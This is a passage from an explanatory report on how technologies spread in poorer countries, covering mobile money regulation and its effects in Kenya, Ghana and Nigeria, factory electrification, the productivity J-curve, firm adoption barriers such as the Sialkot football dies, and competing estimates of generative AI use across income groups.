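Nigeria's central bank, by contrast, barred phone companies from running mobile money services, although they had the customers and the network of phone credit sellers. Its 2009 rules allowed only banks and some other companies to run them. In 2018 it created a licence that phone companies' subsidiaries could hold, and the two largest phone companies, MTN and Airtel, began offering accounts under it in 2022. In the World Bank's Global Findex survey for 2021, about 9 percent of Nigerian adults had a mobile money account, compared with 69 percent in Kenya. The rules may not explain all of this gap, because Nigerian banks had built their own fast transfer system and nearly half of adults had some kind of financial account.

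Ghana's 2008 rules put banks in charge of mobile money and required several of them to take part in each service. MTN launched its service there in 2009, but by 2014 only about 13 percent of adults had a mobile money account. In 2015, the central bank let phone companies issue electronic money through their own subsidiaries. The share of adults with an account rose to 39 percent in 2017 and 60 percent in 2021. More Ghanaians were also buying phones in those years, but the timing suggests that the bank-led rules had slowed adoption.

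Permission alone does not create demand for mobile money, which spread fastest where most people had no bank account. Vodacom and MTN both closed their mobile money services in South Africa in 2016, citing high costs and the large number of people who already had bank accounts.

### How households coped with bad luck

Jack and Suri wanted to know whether cheaper transfers helped families through illness, crop failure or the loss of a job. They surveyed 3,000 Kenyan households in 2008 and found 2,282 of them again in 2009 or 2010. In each round, at least half reported an unexpected setback in the previous six months. Leaving out control variables, their basic equation is

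consumption = α + γ(shock) + μ(user) + β(shock × user)

Here α is the household's usual level of consumption. "Shock" is 1 if the household had a setback and 0 otherwise, and "user" is 1 if someone in the household used M-Pesa and 0 otherwise. A setback changes consumption by γ in a household without M-Pesa and by γ + β in a household with it. Jack and Suri found that γ was about −7 percent, so households without M-Pesa cut their spending after a setback. They also found that γ + β was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so households with M-Pesa mostly did not have to cut back.

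Help from relatives and friends seems to explain this. After a setback, M-Pesa users were about 13 percentage points more likely to receive money, and they received it from more people. The benefits were clearest among the poorest three-fifths of households.

Households that adopted M-Pesa early were richer and better educated, so they might have coped better with setbacks even without it. Jack and Suri therefore accounted for the effects of education, occupation, bank accounts and phone ownership on how well a household withstood a setback. They also repeated the analysis using the number of agents near a household instead of its decision to join. Safaricom's managers had more agent applications than they could process quickly and did not know where their agents were, so they were very unlikely to have been choosing the most resilient villages. In data from before M-Pesa, places that later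 gained many agents had coped with setbacks no better than other places.

A later replication, *Mobile money, risk sharing and transaction costs* (2019), supports the main result using several other methods. It does not confirm that rural people benefited more than city dwellers, though one might expect this because so few rural people had bank accounts.

### Did M-Pesa reduce poverty?

Households can cope better with a setback without becoming less poor. For *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, Suri and Jack (2016) returned to the same households in 2014. They compared those that had gained many agents within a kilometre between 2008 and 2010 with those that had gained few or none.

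The largest effects were in households headed by women. Those that gained six nearby mobile money agents consumed 18.5 percent more per person than those that gained none, and their rate of extreme poverty was 9.2 percentage points lower. In the whole sample, 43 percent of people lived in extreme poverty, then defined as living on less than $1.25 a day. Suri and Jack estimated that mobile money had lifted 194,000 households, or 2 percent of the national total, out of extreme poverty. They also estimated that it had led 185,000 women to make business or retail their main occupation, often switching from farming.

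These figures compare how people were living in 2014. When Suri and Jack measured the change in each household's consumption since 2008, the average effect across all households was slightly negative and not statistically significant. Households headed by women still gained, by about 8.5 percent for six more agents. The change since 2008 is the safer measure because it removes any differences that existed at the start. There is therefore fairly good evidence that households headed by women gained, but only weak evidence that M-Pesa made the average Kenyan household richer. The researchers had also lost track of 35 percent of the households outside Nairobi by 2014, although their results on poverty held up in villages where they had lost fewer.

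Their paper ends by claiming that mobile money causes economic development. The blog post *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study* praises the research as careful but calls this claim a stretch.

Bateman and colleagues reject the findings altogether. Their claim that the study has no control group is wrong, because households that gained few agents serve as one. They also suspect that agents set up where people were getting richer. Suri and Jack found no link between the spread of agents up to 2010 and the household characteristics they could measure, including food consumption in 2007, but agents may have noticed local prospects that no survey recorded.

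Another objection concerns the women who went into business. Bateman and colleagues cite a Kenyan government survey in which about 46 percent of small firms closed within a year of opening, and they argue that new traders mostly take customers from existing ones. Suri and Jack measured consumption in 2014, several years after the agents arrived, so their results should already reflect early failures. The losses of existing traders are a more serious problem. If those traders lived near the same agents, the study's estimate would include their losses, but if they lived in places with few new agents, the estimate would overstate M-Pesa's benefits.

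The critics' most important point is about debt. M-Pesa made it easy to borrow by phone, and a household that spends borrowed money looks better off until it has to repay. Suri and Jack's main results include savings but not debts. The critics also object that most of Safaricom's profits, $620 million in 2019, went to wealthy foreign shareholders, although Kenya's government owned 35 percent of the company. That is a reasonable complaint about who benefits most from M-Pesa, but it does not show that the service failed to make its customers better off.

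Trials in other countries have produced mixed results. The Gates Foundation's *The Impact of Mobile Money on Poverty* (2021) summarises one in Mozambique, where rural households with mobile money invested 28 percent less in farming and more of their members moved away, probably to towns. Across several studies, mobile money had little effect on how much people saved. The foundation promotes mobile money and helped pay for Suri and Jack's research, so it had no obvious reason to play down the benefits. The evidence that mobile money helps families through bad times is considerably stronger than the evidence that it lifts them out of poverty.

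### Most accounts are inactive

The world had 2.3 billion registered mobile money accounts in 2025, according to GSMA's annual survey, *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (Storchi, 2026). Customers had used only 593 million of them in the previous 30 days and 894 million in the previous 90.

| Region | Registered accounts, 2025 | Active in the past 30 days | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
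| East Africa | 537 million | 193 million | 36% |
| West Africa | 517 million | 104 million | 20% |
| South Asia | 473 million | 110 million | 23% |
| East Asia and the Pacific | 455 million | 100 million | 22% |
| World | 2.3 billion | 593 million | 26% |

East and West Africa have almost the same number of registered mobile money accounts, but East Africans actively use nearly twice as many. There are still fewer users than active accounts, because some people have accounts with two or more companies. But almost 190 million adults in low- and middle-income countries had no formal financial account other than mobile money in 2024.

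The total value of transactions passed $2 trillion in 2025. That figure includes deposits and withdrawals as well as payments, so the worker's 2,000 shillings would be counted three times, once when she deposited them, once when she sent them and once when her mother withdrew them.

### Overcharging in Ghana

Mobile money companies set the fees and forbid their agents to change them. In Ghana, agents learn the official fees in training, but customers hear little about them when they sign up. An agent can therefore overcharge customers and keep the difference.

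The economist Francis Annan tested how often agents overcharge by sending trained local people to make real transactions. *Fraud on Mobile Financial Markets* reported a small trial in six communities in 2017. A much larger study followed in 130 rural markets, where agents overcharged on 22 percent of 663 transactions. Customers put the figure at 59 percent, according to J-PAL's *Decreasing Mobile Money Vendor Misconduct through Information Sharing in Ghana*. Dishonest agents were therefore damaging the reputations of honest ones too.

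Annan then randomly divided the markets into four groups. In the first, customers learned the official prices. In the second, they received a free phone number for reporting overcharging. The third group got both and the fourth got neither. Agents knew what their customers had been told.

In markets that received any of this information, the share of transactions with an overcharge fell from 29 percent to about 8 percent. *Misconduct and Reputation under Imperfect Information* (Annan, 2023; later published in the *Journal of Political Economy*) also found that customers used mobile money more and that agents' revenue from it rose by about half. Agents who received no information but worked near those who did also became more honest. Providing both the prices and the phone number worked best. The programme cost about $4 per person.

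Competition between agents also reduces misconduct. When researchers added new agents to villages in rural Ghana, misconduct fell by half, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Increasing Mobile Money Competition Improves Services*. Competition is therefore another advantage of a dense network like Kenya's. In a survey, only 3 percent of Kenyan customers reported overcharging, compared with 33 percent in Uganda and 42 percent in Nigeria. Kenyan customers also pay fees out of their electronic balance, which gives agents less opportunity to charge made-up fees. But the survey relies on customers' own reports, and Ghanaian customers' estimates differed greatly from what the auditors found.

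The companies could have discovered the overcharging by sending people to buy from their agents, as Annan did, but J-PAL reports that they did not monitor agents' behaviour. They had little immediate reason to, since customers paid the overcharges, although the experiment suggests the companies were also losing business.

People other than agents also commit fraud. Some phone customers and pose as company staff to get their PINs, while others send a fake notice of a mistaken payment and ask for the money back. Mobile money companies told GSMA that fraud was growing in 2025. In July of that year, Pakistan's central bank required biometric checks for mobile money transactions made in person with an agent.

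### App lenders in Kenya

Phones also made lending cheap. M-Shwari, a savings and loan account from Safaricom and the Commercial Bank of Africa, opened in late 2012 and had more than 15 million accounts by the time Bateman and colleagues wrote about it. The central bank could supervise it because a licensed bank ran it.

Other lenders fell outside the central bank's authority because they lent their own money and took no deposits. From 2014, companies such as Tala and Branch offered loans through smartphone apps, assessing applicants partly by the data on their phones and paying out through M-Pesa within minutes. Dozens of other companies followed. Some charged very high interest and hid the true price. Others copied borrowers' contact lists and tried to shame those who paid late by calling their relatives and employers. Bateman and colleagues also report that young people on low incomes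 were borrowing to gamble, since they could take out the loan and place the bet on the same phone.

Borrowers, journalists and researchers drew attention to these problems before the authorities could do much about them. In May 2018, Reuters reported that Kenya planned to regulate the lenders. In April 2020, the central bank used its existing powers to bar unregulated lenders from reporting defaulters to the country's credit bureaus. Parliament gave the bank authority over the lenders in December 2021. The bank's licensing rules took effect in March 2022 and prohibited threats and calls to a borrower's contacts. By September, 288 companies had applied for licences and the bank had approved 10.

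### Counting the delay

| | M-Pesa in Kenya | Agent overcharging in Ghana | App lending in Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service began | March 2007 | 2009 | 2014 |
| Someone documented the harm | No comparable harm before the law | 2017 | May 2018 at the latest |
| Government responded | 2011 (law) | 2020 (policy on digital finance) | March 2022 (licensing rules) |
| From start to response | About 4 years | About 11 years | About 8 years |
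| From evidence to response | Not applicable | About 3 years | Almost 4 years |

The harm began before anyone documented it, so customers waited longer than the last row suggests. Kenya had no rule for app lenders until 2022, whereas in Ghana agents were breaking an existing price rule and nobody was checking. The 2020 policy was a general plan for better oversight, and it could not stop overcharging unless someone enforced it.

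In both cases, it took longer for anyone to produce good evidence than for the government to respond to it. Ghana's regulators could have cut the wait for good evidence from about eight years to one or two with a regular audit like Annan's pilot, which needed only a few trained customers and a list of official prices.

### Was it right to permit first?

Kenya's central bank was probably right to let M-Pesa operate before there was a law to govern it. If the bank had made Safaricom wait for the 2011 law, Kenyans would have gone without the service in the aftermath of the election violence of early 2008 and during the drought that followed, when many families badly needed help from relatives. The experience of Nigeria and Ghana suggests that cautious rules can delay a country's use of mobile money by years.

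The central bank also kept some control while it waited for a law. It dealt with one large company that needed its goodwill, it knew roughly where the customers' money was, and its limits on balances capped how much each customer could lose. Kenya was partly lucky too, because none of the banks holding the trust accounts failed during those four years.

Letting one company grow so large had drawbacks. Safaricom did not open its agent network to rival phone companies and banks until 2014, seven years after the launch. In September 2025, the central bank was still announcing plans to lower the price of mobile money transfers.

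The app lenders also started without a law, but the central bank had set no limits for them and had no power to demand their records or shut them down. A borrower whose lender had called her employer could complain to the company or to a journalist, but neither complaint could force the lender to stop. Kenya could have let the lenders start in 2014 and still required each one to register, publish its prices and report complaints. That would have taken much less work than the full licensing system of 2022 and might have revealed the abuses years earlier. It is reasonable to let a new service, including one built on AI, start before a law covers it if a regulator can see what is happening and intervene.

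## Why early arrival often does not become productive use

Comin and Mestieri estimate that non-Western countries use technologies on average 47 percent as intensively as Western ones. Studies of individual factories and firms help explain why. Buying a new technology is often easier than changing how people work, and most of the benefit can depend on that change. Even American factories, which had electricity early, took about 40 years to get the most out of it.

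### Electric motors in old factories

The economic historian Paul David drew attention to this delay in 1990, when economists were wondering why computers had not yet raised productivity much.

In an American factory of 1880, a steam engine or water wheel turned a long metal shaft under the ceiling. Leather belts carried power from the shaft to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to it. The shafts and belts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how electric motors replaced this system in stages:

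1. From about 1883, some owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Connecticut in the 1890s, one motor drove 1,200 looms.
2. Factories then divided their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor.
3. Finally, they put a separate motor on each machine and got rid of the shafts.

The first stage hardly changed how people worked. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes much larger changes in the third, when factories no longer needed heavy shafts overhead. Owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order of the work. Materials moved through the factory faster, and one department could stop for changes while the others kept running.

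For about three decades, output in American manufacturing grew less than 1 percent a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it. It then grew more than 5 percent a year faster between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause such as electricity. By 1929, electric motors provided about 78 percent of the capacity for driving machinery.

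David and Wright attribute the delay mainly to old factories that still worked well enough. Replacing one with a factory designed around electric motors did not pay until the old one wore out or business was booming. Power from the utilities also became much cheaper only after about 1914.

Some factories gained from electrification before the gains appeared in national figures. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, found that manufacturers that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that did not. It also links delays in adoption to power transmission and finance.

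A country with few old factories could in principle go straight to the third stage, but a new factory still needs reliable power and people who know how to organise it.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a business takes time and money, and most of this spending does not appear in official statistics as investment. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) argues that the statistics therefore understate productivity soon after a general purpose technology arrives and overstate it later.

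Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. When it starts using AI, it takes 10 of them off production for two years to organise its records, redesign jobs and train their colleagues. In the third year they return to production, and the better organisation adds 5 units a year.

| Year | Workers making goods | Goods produced | Measured productivity | Productivity counting the reorganisation |
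|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 onward | 100 | 105 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

The last column counts the reorganisation as output worth 10 units a year while workers build it, and as an extra input worth 5 units a year once it is in use. Measured productivity excludes the reorganisation, so it dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly in a J shape. The firm gives up 20 units of goods and, ignoring interest, needs four years of higher output to recover them.

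An earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), gives a formula for the error in growth rates. For one type of investment, true productivity growth minus measured growth is

(m − 1) × s × (g<sub>I</sub> − g<sub>K</sub>)

Here m is the total value created by each dollar of recorded investment, including the hidden part, and s is recorded investment as a share of output. The last two terms are the growth rates of investment and of the capital stock. If m is 3, s is 2 percent, and investment grows 20 percent a year while the capital stock grows 5 percent, official figures understate productivity growth by 0.6 percentage points. Once investment grows more slowly than the capital stock, official figures overstate productivity growth.

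Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official measure once unrecorded investment connected with computers and software is counted. They infer this investment from stock prices, assuming that a company worth much more than its recorded assets must own unrecorded ones. Monopoly profits or an overvalued stock market could also raise a company's share price, so the estimate is less certain than it looks.

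The later rise comes only to firms that make the investment. If the firm in the example had bought the software and carried on as before, it would have stayed near 100 units. A firm that cannot borrow may not survive two years of lower sales, even if the reorganisation would eventually pay for itself. Disappointing productivity in a poor country could therefore mean that firms are still reorganising, or that they have not started.

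### Computers on the desk, accounts on paper

Most surveys record whether a firm has a technology. The World Bank survey in *Bridging the Technological Divide* (Cirera, Comin and Cruz, 2022) also recorded which method the firm used most for each task. Between 2019 and 2021, it covered more than 13,000 workplaces in 11 countries, from Malawi and Burkina Faso to Poland and South Korea.

| Task and method | Firms that use it at all | Firms that use it most |
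|---|---|---|
| **Administration, in firms with computers (8 countries)** | | |
| Handwriting | 66.2% | 19.5% |
| Standard software, such as Excel | 87.6% | 47.5% |
| Specialised software | 49.4% | 21.1% |
| Software linking the whole business | 21.1% | 10.6% |
| **Payments, in all firms (11 countries)** | | |
| Cash | 89.0% | 50.5% |
| Online banking | 50.7% | 15.6% |
| Online payment platform | 35.8% | 1.5% |

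About a fifth of firms with computers still did most of their accounts, finance and personnel work by hand. More than a third could use an online payment platform, but hardly any relied on one. The figure for administrative work is better evidence of how firms choose to work, because payment methods also depend on customers, many of whom prefer cash.

The typical firm in a poor country is probably further behind than this. Both sets of averages give South Korea the same weight as each poorer country, and the payment figures also include Poland. The survey left out firms with fewer than five workers and, except in Senegal, informal (unregistered) firms.

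Poor countries also have fewer firms that could use advanced technology well. For every thousand people, Kenya has less than one formal business with more than 10 employees, compared with about 6.5 in South Korea. Kenya's use of a business technology could therefore remain low even if every Kenyan firm used it as well as a similar Korean firm.

Cirera and colleagues found that leapfrogging was rare in industry-specific technologies. Digital tools for farming or manufacturing often come built into expensive machinery. A farm cannot use satellite-guided harvesting, for example, without a harvester. Payments and bookkeeping are easier to digitise because they require less equipment.

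Some firms may not know how far behind they are. According to the World Bank's research summary *Technology Adoption by Firms in Developing Countries* (2022), market competition is an important driver of adoption. Firms can also change quickly when they have to. In a separate survey of more than 60 countries, about 45 percent of firms started or increased their use of digital platforms in response to the COVID-19 pandemic.

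### Why footballs in Sialkot wasted material

A firm may fail to use a technology even when it is free, profitable and almost ready to use. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) studied this in Sialkot, a Pakistani city that makes 30 million footballs a year.

A standard football has 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels. Workers cut them from sheets of artificial leather with a die, a metal cutter pressed into the sheet. The researchers invented a die that cut more pentagons from each sheet. It reduced the cost of material per pentagon by about 7 percent and total costs by about 1 percent, in an industry where profit margins averaged 8 percent.

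In May 2012, researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms. Fifteen months later, only five had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. When the researchers asked the other firms why they hadn't, the most common answer was that employees resisted it.

More than 90 percent of firms paid their cutters only by the piece, and the new die slowed them down, at least while they were learning. A cutter who made 10 percent fewer pieces would earn 10 percent less, while the owner kept all the savings on material. Some workers therefore told owners the die was worse than it was. One large firm that paid its cutters a monthly salary with a performance bonus bought 40 of the dies, although it had not received a free one.

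The researchers then ran a second experiment with 26 firms that had received the die but were not using it. At 13 of these firms, they offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings, for showing the owner that they could work with the die. Five of these firms adopted the die within six months. None of the other 13 did, though one adopted it later.

The typical firm stood to save about $413 a month, so an owner could have paid both bonuses and recovered the money in three weeks. Owners may not have thought of this, or may have found it too much trouble to change how they paid people. The experiment was small, and eight of the 13 firms where bonuses were offered still did not adopt the die within six months, so pay was probably not the only obstacle. But two common explanations for slow adoption fit poorly here, because the firms faced strong competition in export markets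 and the die required few other changes.

The same conflict could arise with AI. An employee who expects an AI tool to reduce her pay or eliminate her job has a good reason to tell her manager that it doesn't work.

### Technologies designed for richer countries

In 2001, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti proposed another explanation, known as the appropriate-technology argument. Inventors design mainly for rich countries, where they can charge the most and enforce their patents. Workers there are better educated on average, so inventors develop machines and software that make skilled workers more productive. Poor countries import the same products but have fewer skilled workers to use them, so their output per worker is lower even if they can obtain every technology as easily as rich countries can.

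Low wages can also make a labor-saving tool not worth buying. Suppose an AI subscription costs $20 a month. A firm that pays its staff $15 an hour recovers the cost if the tool saves 80 minutes of work a month. A firm that pays $1 an hour needs to save 20 hours, so it may be right not to subscribe.

American history offers some support for this. Between about 1910 and the early 1920s, the hourly wages of industrial workers rose 50 to 70 percent relative to other prices, largely because mass immigration from Europe had ended. David and Wright argue that higher wages and electrification together produced the productivity surge of the 1920s, but they do not measure how much each contributed.

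Cheap labour does not explain what happened in Sialkot, where the new die saved material but required slightly more labour. That should have suited a low-wage country well. Nor does cheap labour discourage people from using technology for work that nobody nearby can do. People in a village without a doctor do not compare the price of an AI health adviser with a doctor's wage, though they do need advice suited to local patients.

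### Can a country grow rich without factories?

Calestous Juma, a Harvard scholar of innovation in Africa, objected to calling the mobile phone's spread a leap in development. As Quartz reports, he pointed out that no advanced economy had become one by skipping industrialisation. Phones let tens of millions of Africans communicate but did not create the infrastructure that industry needs. Juma also doubted that countries industrialise by processing their own raw materials. He thought they process them because they already have capable industries.

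One reply is that digital services can raise incomes without local factories. Phones increased the profits of Kerala's fishermen by 8 percent, and M-Pesa helped Kenyan families keep up their spending after a setback. Today's rich countries industrialised before anyone could sell services over the internet, so their history cannot show that factories will always be necessary.

These gains are small compared with the income gap between countries. In 2000, average income in Western countries was 7.2 times the average elsewhere, according to Comin and Mestieri. Phones helped fishermen sell their fish better, but they still caught the same fish in the same boats. Closing the income gap would require far more productive work in factories or services, both of which need reliable power and skilled people. Juma is therefore persuasive in warning about infrastructure, but less so in claiming that every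 country must industrialise as earlier ones did.

### Which complements take longest

Money can buy computers, software and a generator within weeks. It can also pay for a short training course or a bonus like the one in Sialkot, although the researchers there took over a year to discover that the firms needed one. New buildings and production lines take years, and owners may wait until the old ones wear out. A reliable grid usually takes longer still, because the utility must first stop losing money on its customers.

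Experience and education take the longest to build. Comin (2014), in *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence*, conjectures that differences in technological knowledge explain why rich countries have pulled ahead in how intensively they use technologies. People learn a technology by using it at work and studying it at school, but a country that has used little of it has few people who can teach it. Firms also tend to find uses for a new technology through their experience with an older one, which is why Comin considers leapfrogging exceptional. However, some technologies, such as mobile phones, have spread widely without much prior knowledge.

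Better schooling reaches the workforce slowly. Children who start at better schools at age six in 2027 will finish twelve years of education in 2039. If people work for 40 years and the workforce stays the same size, school-leavers replace about one worker in 40 each year. Graduates of the better schools would then make up half the workforce in about 2059. They would reach that share sooner in countries with young, growing workforces, and AI might speed up some learning for adults already at work.

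## How much AI is used in poorer countries today

Microsoft estimates that 16 percent of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global South used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 29 percent in the Global North. Generative AI means tools such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content on request. The Global South average mainly reflects China, India and other middle-income countries, where most of its people live. For low-income countries, the two main ways of counting users give estimates that differ more than tenfold.

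### The gap has grown, but the ratio has barely changed

Microsoft's latest figures, released in September 2026, cover 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). In the table, the shares up to early 2026 come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the latest shares come from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

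| Period | Global North | Global South | World | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio of North to South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the divide as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio between North and South hardly changed. Over the period in the table, the share of people using AI rose by 26 percent in the North and 24 percent in the South. Similar growth rates can still widen the gap in points, because the two groups started at different levels. If AI use doubled everywhere, the gap would double and the ratio would stay the same.

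Microsoft also reports that adoption in early 2026 grew more than twice as fast in the North as in the South, rising 2.8 percentage points compared with 1.3. But relative to each group's starting level, the increases were 11 percent and 9 percent.

Which countries seem to be doing well also depends on whether growth in AI use is measured in percentage points or in proportion to earlier use. The ten economies with the largest percentage-point gains in the second half of 2025 were all high-income, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025*. Thailand, Mongolia, Laos, Vietnam and Cambodia were among the 15 economies where use grew fastest proportionally between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. Use grew by 31 percent in Laos, but only from about 6 to 8 percent of working-age people. In the United States it grew by 19 percent, from 26 to 31 percent of working-age people.

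The North had passed 16.2 percent before the series began, so the South's usage lags by at least a year. The series is too short to measure the full lag.

### From Windows computers to whole populations

Microsoft does not survey people about their use of AI. It starts with activity logs from Windows computers and scales them up to whole populations. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, describe the method:

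1. They find the share of a country's Windows users who visited any of 19 AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. They leave out people who have turned off data sharing, and those with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity of any kind in a month.
2. They multiply this share by an index of how many computers and tablets the country has per working-age person. This gives the share of people who use AI on a computer.
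3. They multiply that result by the ratio of phone to desktop web traffic in the country, which gives the share who use AI on a phone.
4. They add the two shares and subtract an estimate of the people who use AI on both.

Suppose 30 percent of a country's recorded Windows users visit an AI tool, the computer index is 0.1, and phones produce twice as much web traffic as computers. The method estimates that 3 percent of working-age people use AI on a computer and 6 percent on a phone. It assumes that using AI on one device is unrelated to using it on the other, so 6 percent of the computer users, or about 0.2 percent of working-age people, use AI on both. Counting these people only once gives a total of 8.8 percent.

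Step 3 uses no data on AI use on phones. Instead, it assumes that AI's share of activity is the same on phones as on computers, and it treats a ratio of web traffic as a ratio of people. These assumptions matter most where few people own a computer. A Windows user in a poor country is often an office worker or a student, while someone whose only device is a phone may have less use for a chatbot and less mobile data to run it. If so, Microsoft's estimate is too high. It could also be too low, because people who use AI inside a messaging app may never visit any of the 19 tools.

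For the computer index in step 2, Misra and colleagues gave the country with the fewest computers per person the minimum score of 0.1, because they thought estimates for such countries would otherwise be unrealistically low. If only 2 percent of people in the example had a computer, using 0.02 instead of 0.1 would cut the estimate from 8.8 to 1.8 percent.

The way the index is calculated also creates a link between income and AI use. Misra and colleagues report a correlation of 0.83 between GDP per person and AI use, where 1 would mean that countries rank in the same order on both. But richer countries have more computers, so they get higher estimates even if their Windows users are no more likely to use AI.

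A single visit counts the same as daily use, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). In 2026, Microsoft also began counting users over three-month periods instead of six-month ones. Occasional users are less likely to appear in a shorter period, so use may have grown slightly faster than the table suggests.

### Most of the poorest countries have no figure of their own

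Microsoft has too little data to estimate AI use separately in many small or poor countries, so it pools neighbouring countries and gives them all the same figure. In mid-2025 that figure was 8.7 percent for both Nigeria and Niger, although Nigeria's GDP per person was about two and a half times Niger's. It was 6.4 percent for Ethiopia, Somalia, Uganda and five other countries in the region.

Misra and colleagues list 18 economies with GDP per person below $1,000. All except Gambia and Lesotho have a regional figure for AI use, which they share with other countries. Some of these figures are implausible when compared with internet use, since they imply that 66 percent of Ugandans who are online use AI, compared with 28 percent of Americans. Microsoft's data are therefore almost useless for comparing one low-income country with another.

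The estimates for middle-income countries are more informative, because most of these countries have their own estimate. They ranged from 5 percent in Cambodia to 25 percent in Jordan, which was almost as high as in the United States. The estimate was 14 percent for India and 16 percent for Brazil.

### Web traffic gives much lower estimates

World Bank researchers Liu, Huang and Wang (2025), in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, measured AI use by website visits, using estimates from Semrush, a company that tracks web traffic. The table shows the results for ChatGPT, which received 77 percent of visits to the 60 most popular generative AI tools in April 2025.

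| Income group | Internet users who used ChatGPT, April 2024 | Internet users who used ChatGPT, April 2025 | Visits per ChatGPT user, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 17.3% | 24.3% | 8.0 |
| Upper-middle | 4.2% | 5.8% | 7.8 |
| Lower-middle | 3.9% | 4.7% | 8.2 |
| Low | 0.3% | 0.7% | 12.4 |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the average number of ChatGPT visits per internet user, which is 1.95 a month in high-income countries and 0.08 in low-income ones. All of this difference arises because a smaller share of internet users in low-income countries use ChatGPT. The few people who use it there visit more often than users elsewhere, and they are probably unusually well connected.

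Low-income countries produced 0.2 percent of ChatGPT's traffic. Middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, produced more than 40 percent in mid-2025, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025).

The share of internet users who used ChatGPT rose by more percentage points in high-income countries than in any other income group. The share in high-income countries was 66 times that in low-income countries in 2024 and 36 times in 2025, because use in low-income countries grew quickly from almost nothing. The ratio between high-income and lower-middle-income countries rose from 4.4 to 5.2. In lower-middle-income countries, the number of ChatGPT users grew by 37 percent, nearly as fast as the 43 percent in high-income countries, but the number of people online also grew quickly, and many of them did not use ChatGPT.

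Web traffic is also an imperfect measure. Semrush captures phone apps only partly, which probably matters most in poorer countries. It cannot detect AI built into other services, or a company's use of a model through its own software. People who use a VPN, which hides their location, may be counted in the wrong country. ChatGPT also has little presence in China, where other companies dominate, but the gap between richer and poorer countries remains when rival tools are included. The average internet user visited the 60 tools 1.9 times a month in high-income countries, 0.5 times in upper-middle-income, 0.4 times in lower-middle-income and 0.08 times in low-income ones.

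The ratios involving low-income countries are also unstable. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) uses Semrush data for May 2025 and reports almost 50 times as many ChatGPT visits per internet user in high-income countries as in low-income ones. That is about twice the ratio in Liu and colleagues' Semrush figures for the month before. Semrush sometimes revises its estimates, and the numbers for low-income countries are so small that any ratio is sensitive to these revisions. The paper also cites evidence from Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, that usage scores in poorer countries are about a tenth of those in high-income ones.

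### Do people use AI once they are online?

The two methods give different answers about where most users live. Microsoft's averages imply that about two-thirds of the world's AI users are in the Global South, while Liu and colleagues' figures put 57 percent of ChatGPT's users in high-income countries. China explains part of the difference, but the methods also differ more fundamentally on what people do once they have internet access.

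Misra and colleagues looked at the 15 countries with the lowest internet use among those with individual estimates. On average, 23 percent of internet users in these countries used AI, compared with 20 percent in the other countries. The figure was 34 percent in Zambia and 33 percent in Pakistan. They concluded that the main barrier in such countries is access, not lack of interest. If so, getting more people online would close much of the gap. Liu and colleagues' estimates of 4.7 and 0.7 percent suggest instead that most people in poorer countries would still not use AI after getting online.

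The two estimates differ most for low-income countries. If about a quarter of people there were online in 2025, the web-traffic estimate of 0.7 percent of internet users equals about 0.2 percent of the population. Microsoft's estimates for most low-income African countries were between 6 and 9 percent of working-age people. Excluding children and older people explains some of this gap, but web-traffic data would still have to miss more than nine in ten users for the two methods to agree.

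Misra and colleagues' evidence for high demand is fairly weak. Their computer index has a minimum value, which raises estimates most where computers are scarcest, and dividing by a small number of internet users magnifies the error. The first people to get online also tend to be richer and better educated than those who come online later, and Misra and colleagues accept that later users may take up AI more slowly.

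They found some support in Google searches for "ChatGPT", which were exceptionally common in Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama. But they estimated that only 6 percent of working-age Sri Lankans used AI, a slightly smaller share than in Bangladesh, so the searches do not match their estimates very well.

Microsoft's more recent averages fall between these positions. In early 2026, Microsoft put internet access at 90 percent in the Global North and 66 percent in the Global South. Dividing AI use by internet access implies that about 31 percent of people online in the North use AI, compared with 23 percent in the South. The ratio of Northern to Southern use falls from 1.8 among all people to 1.3 among people online, so on these figures internet access explains about half of the gap.

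AI use in low-income countries probably falls between the two sets of estimates. Household surveys could narrow the range by asking people which AI tools they use, including on phones, and how often. Misra and colleagues found few comparable surveys outside the United States.

### A few occupations account for most use

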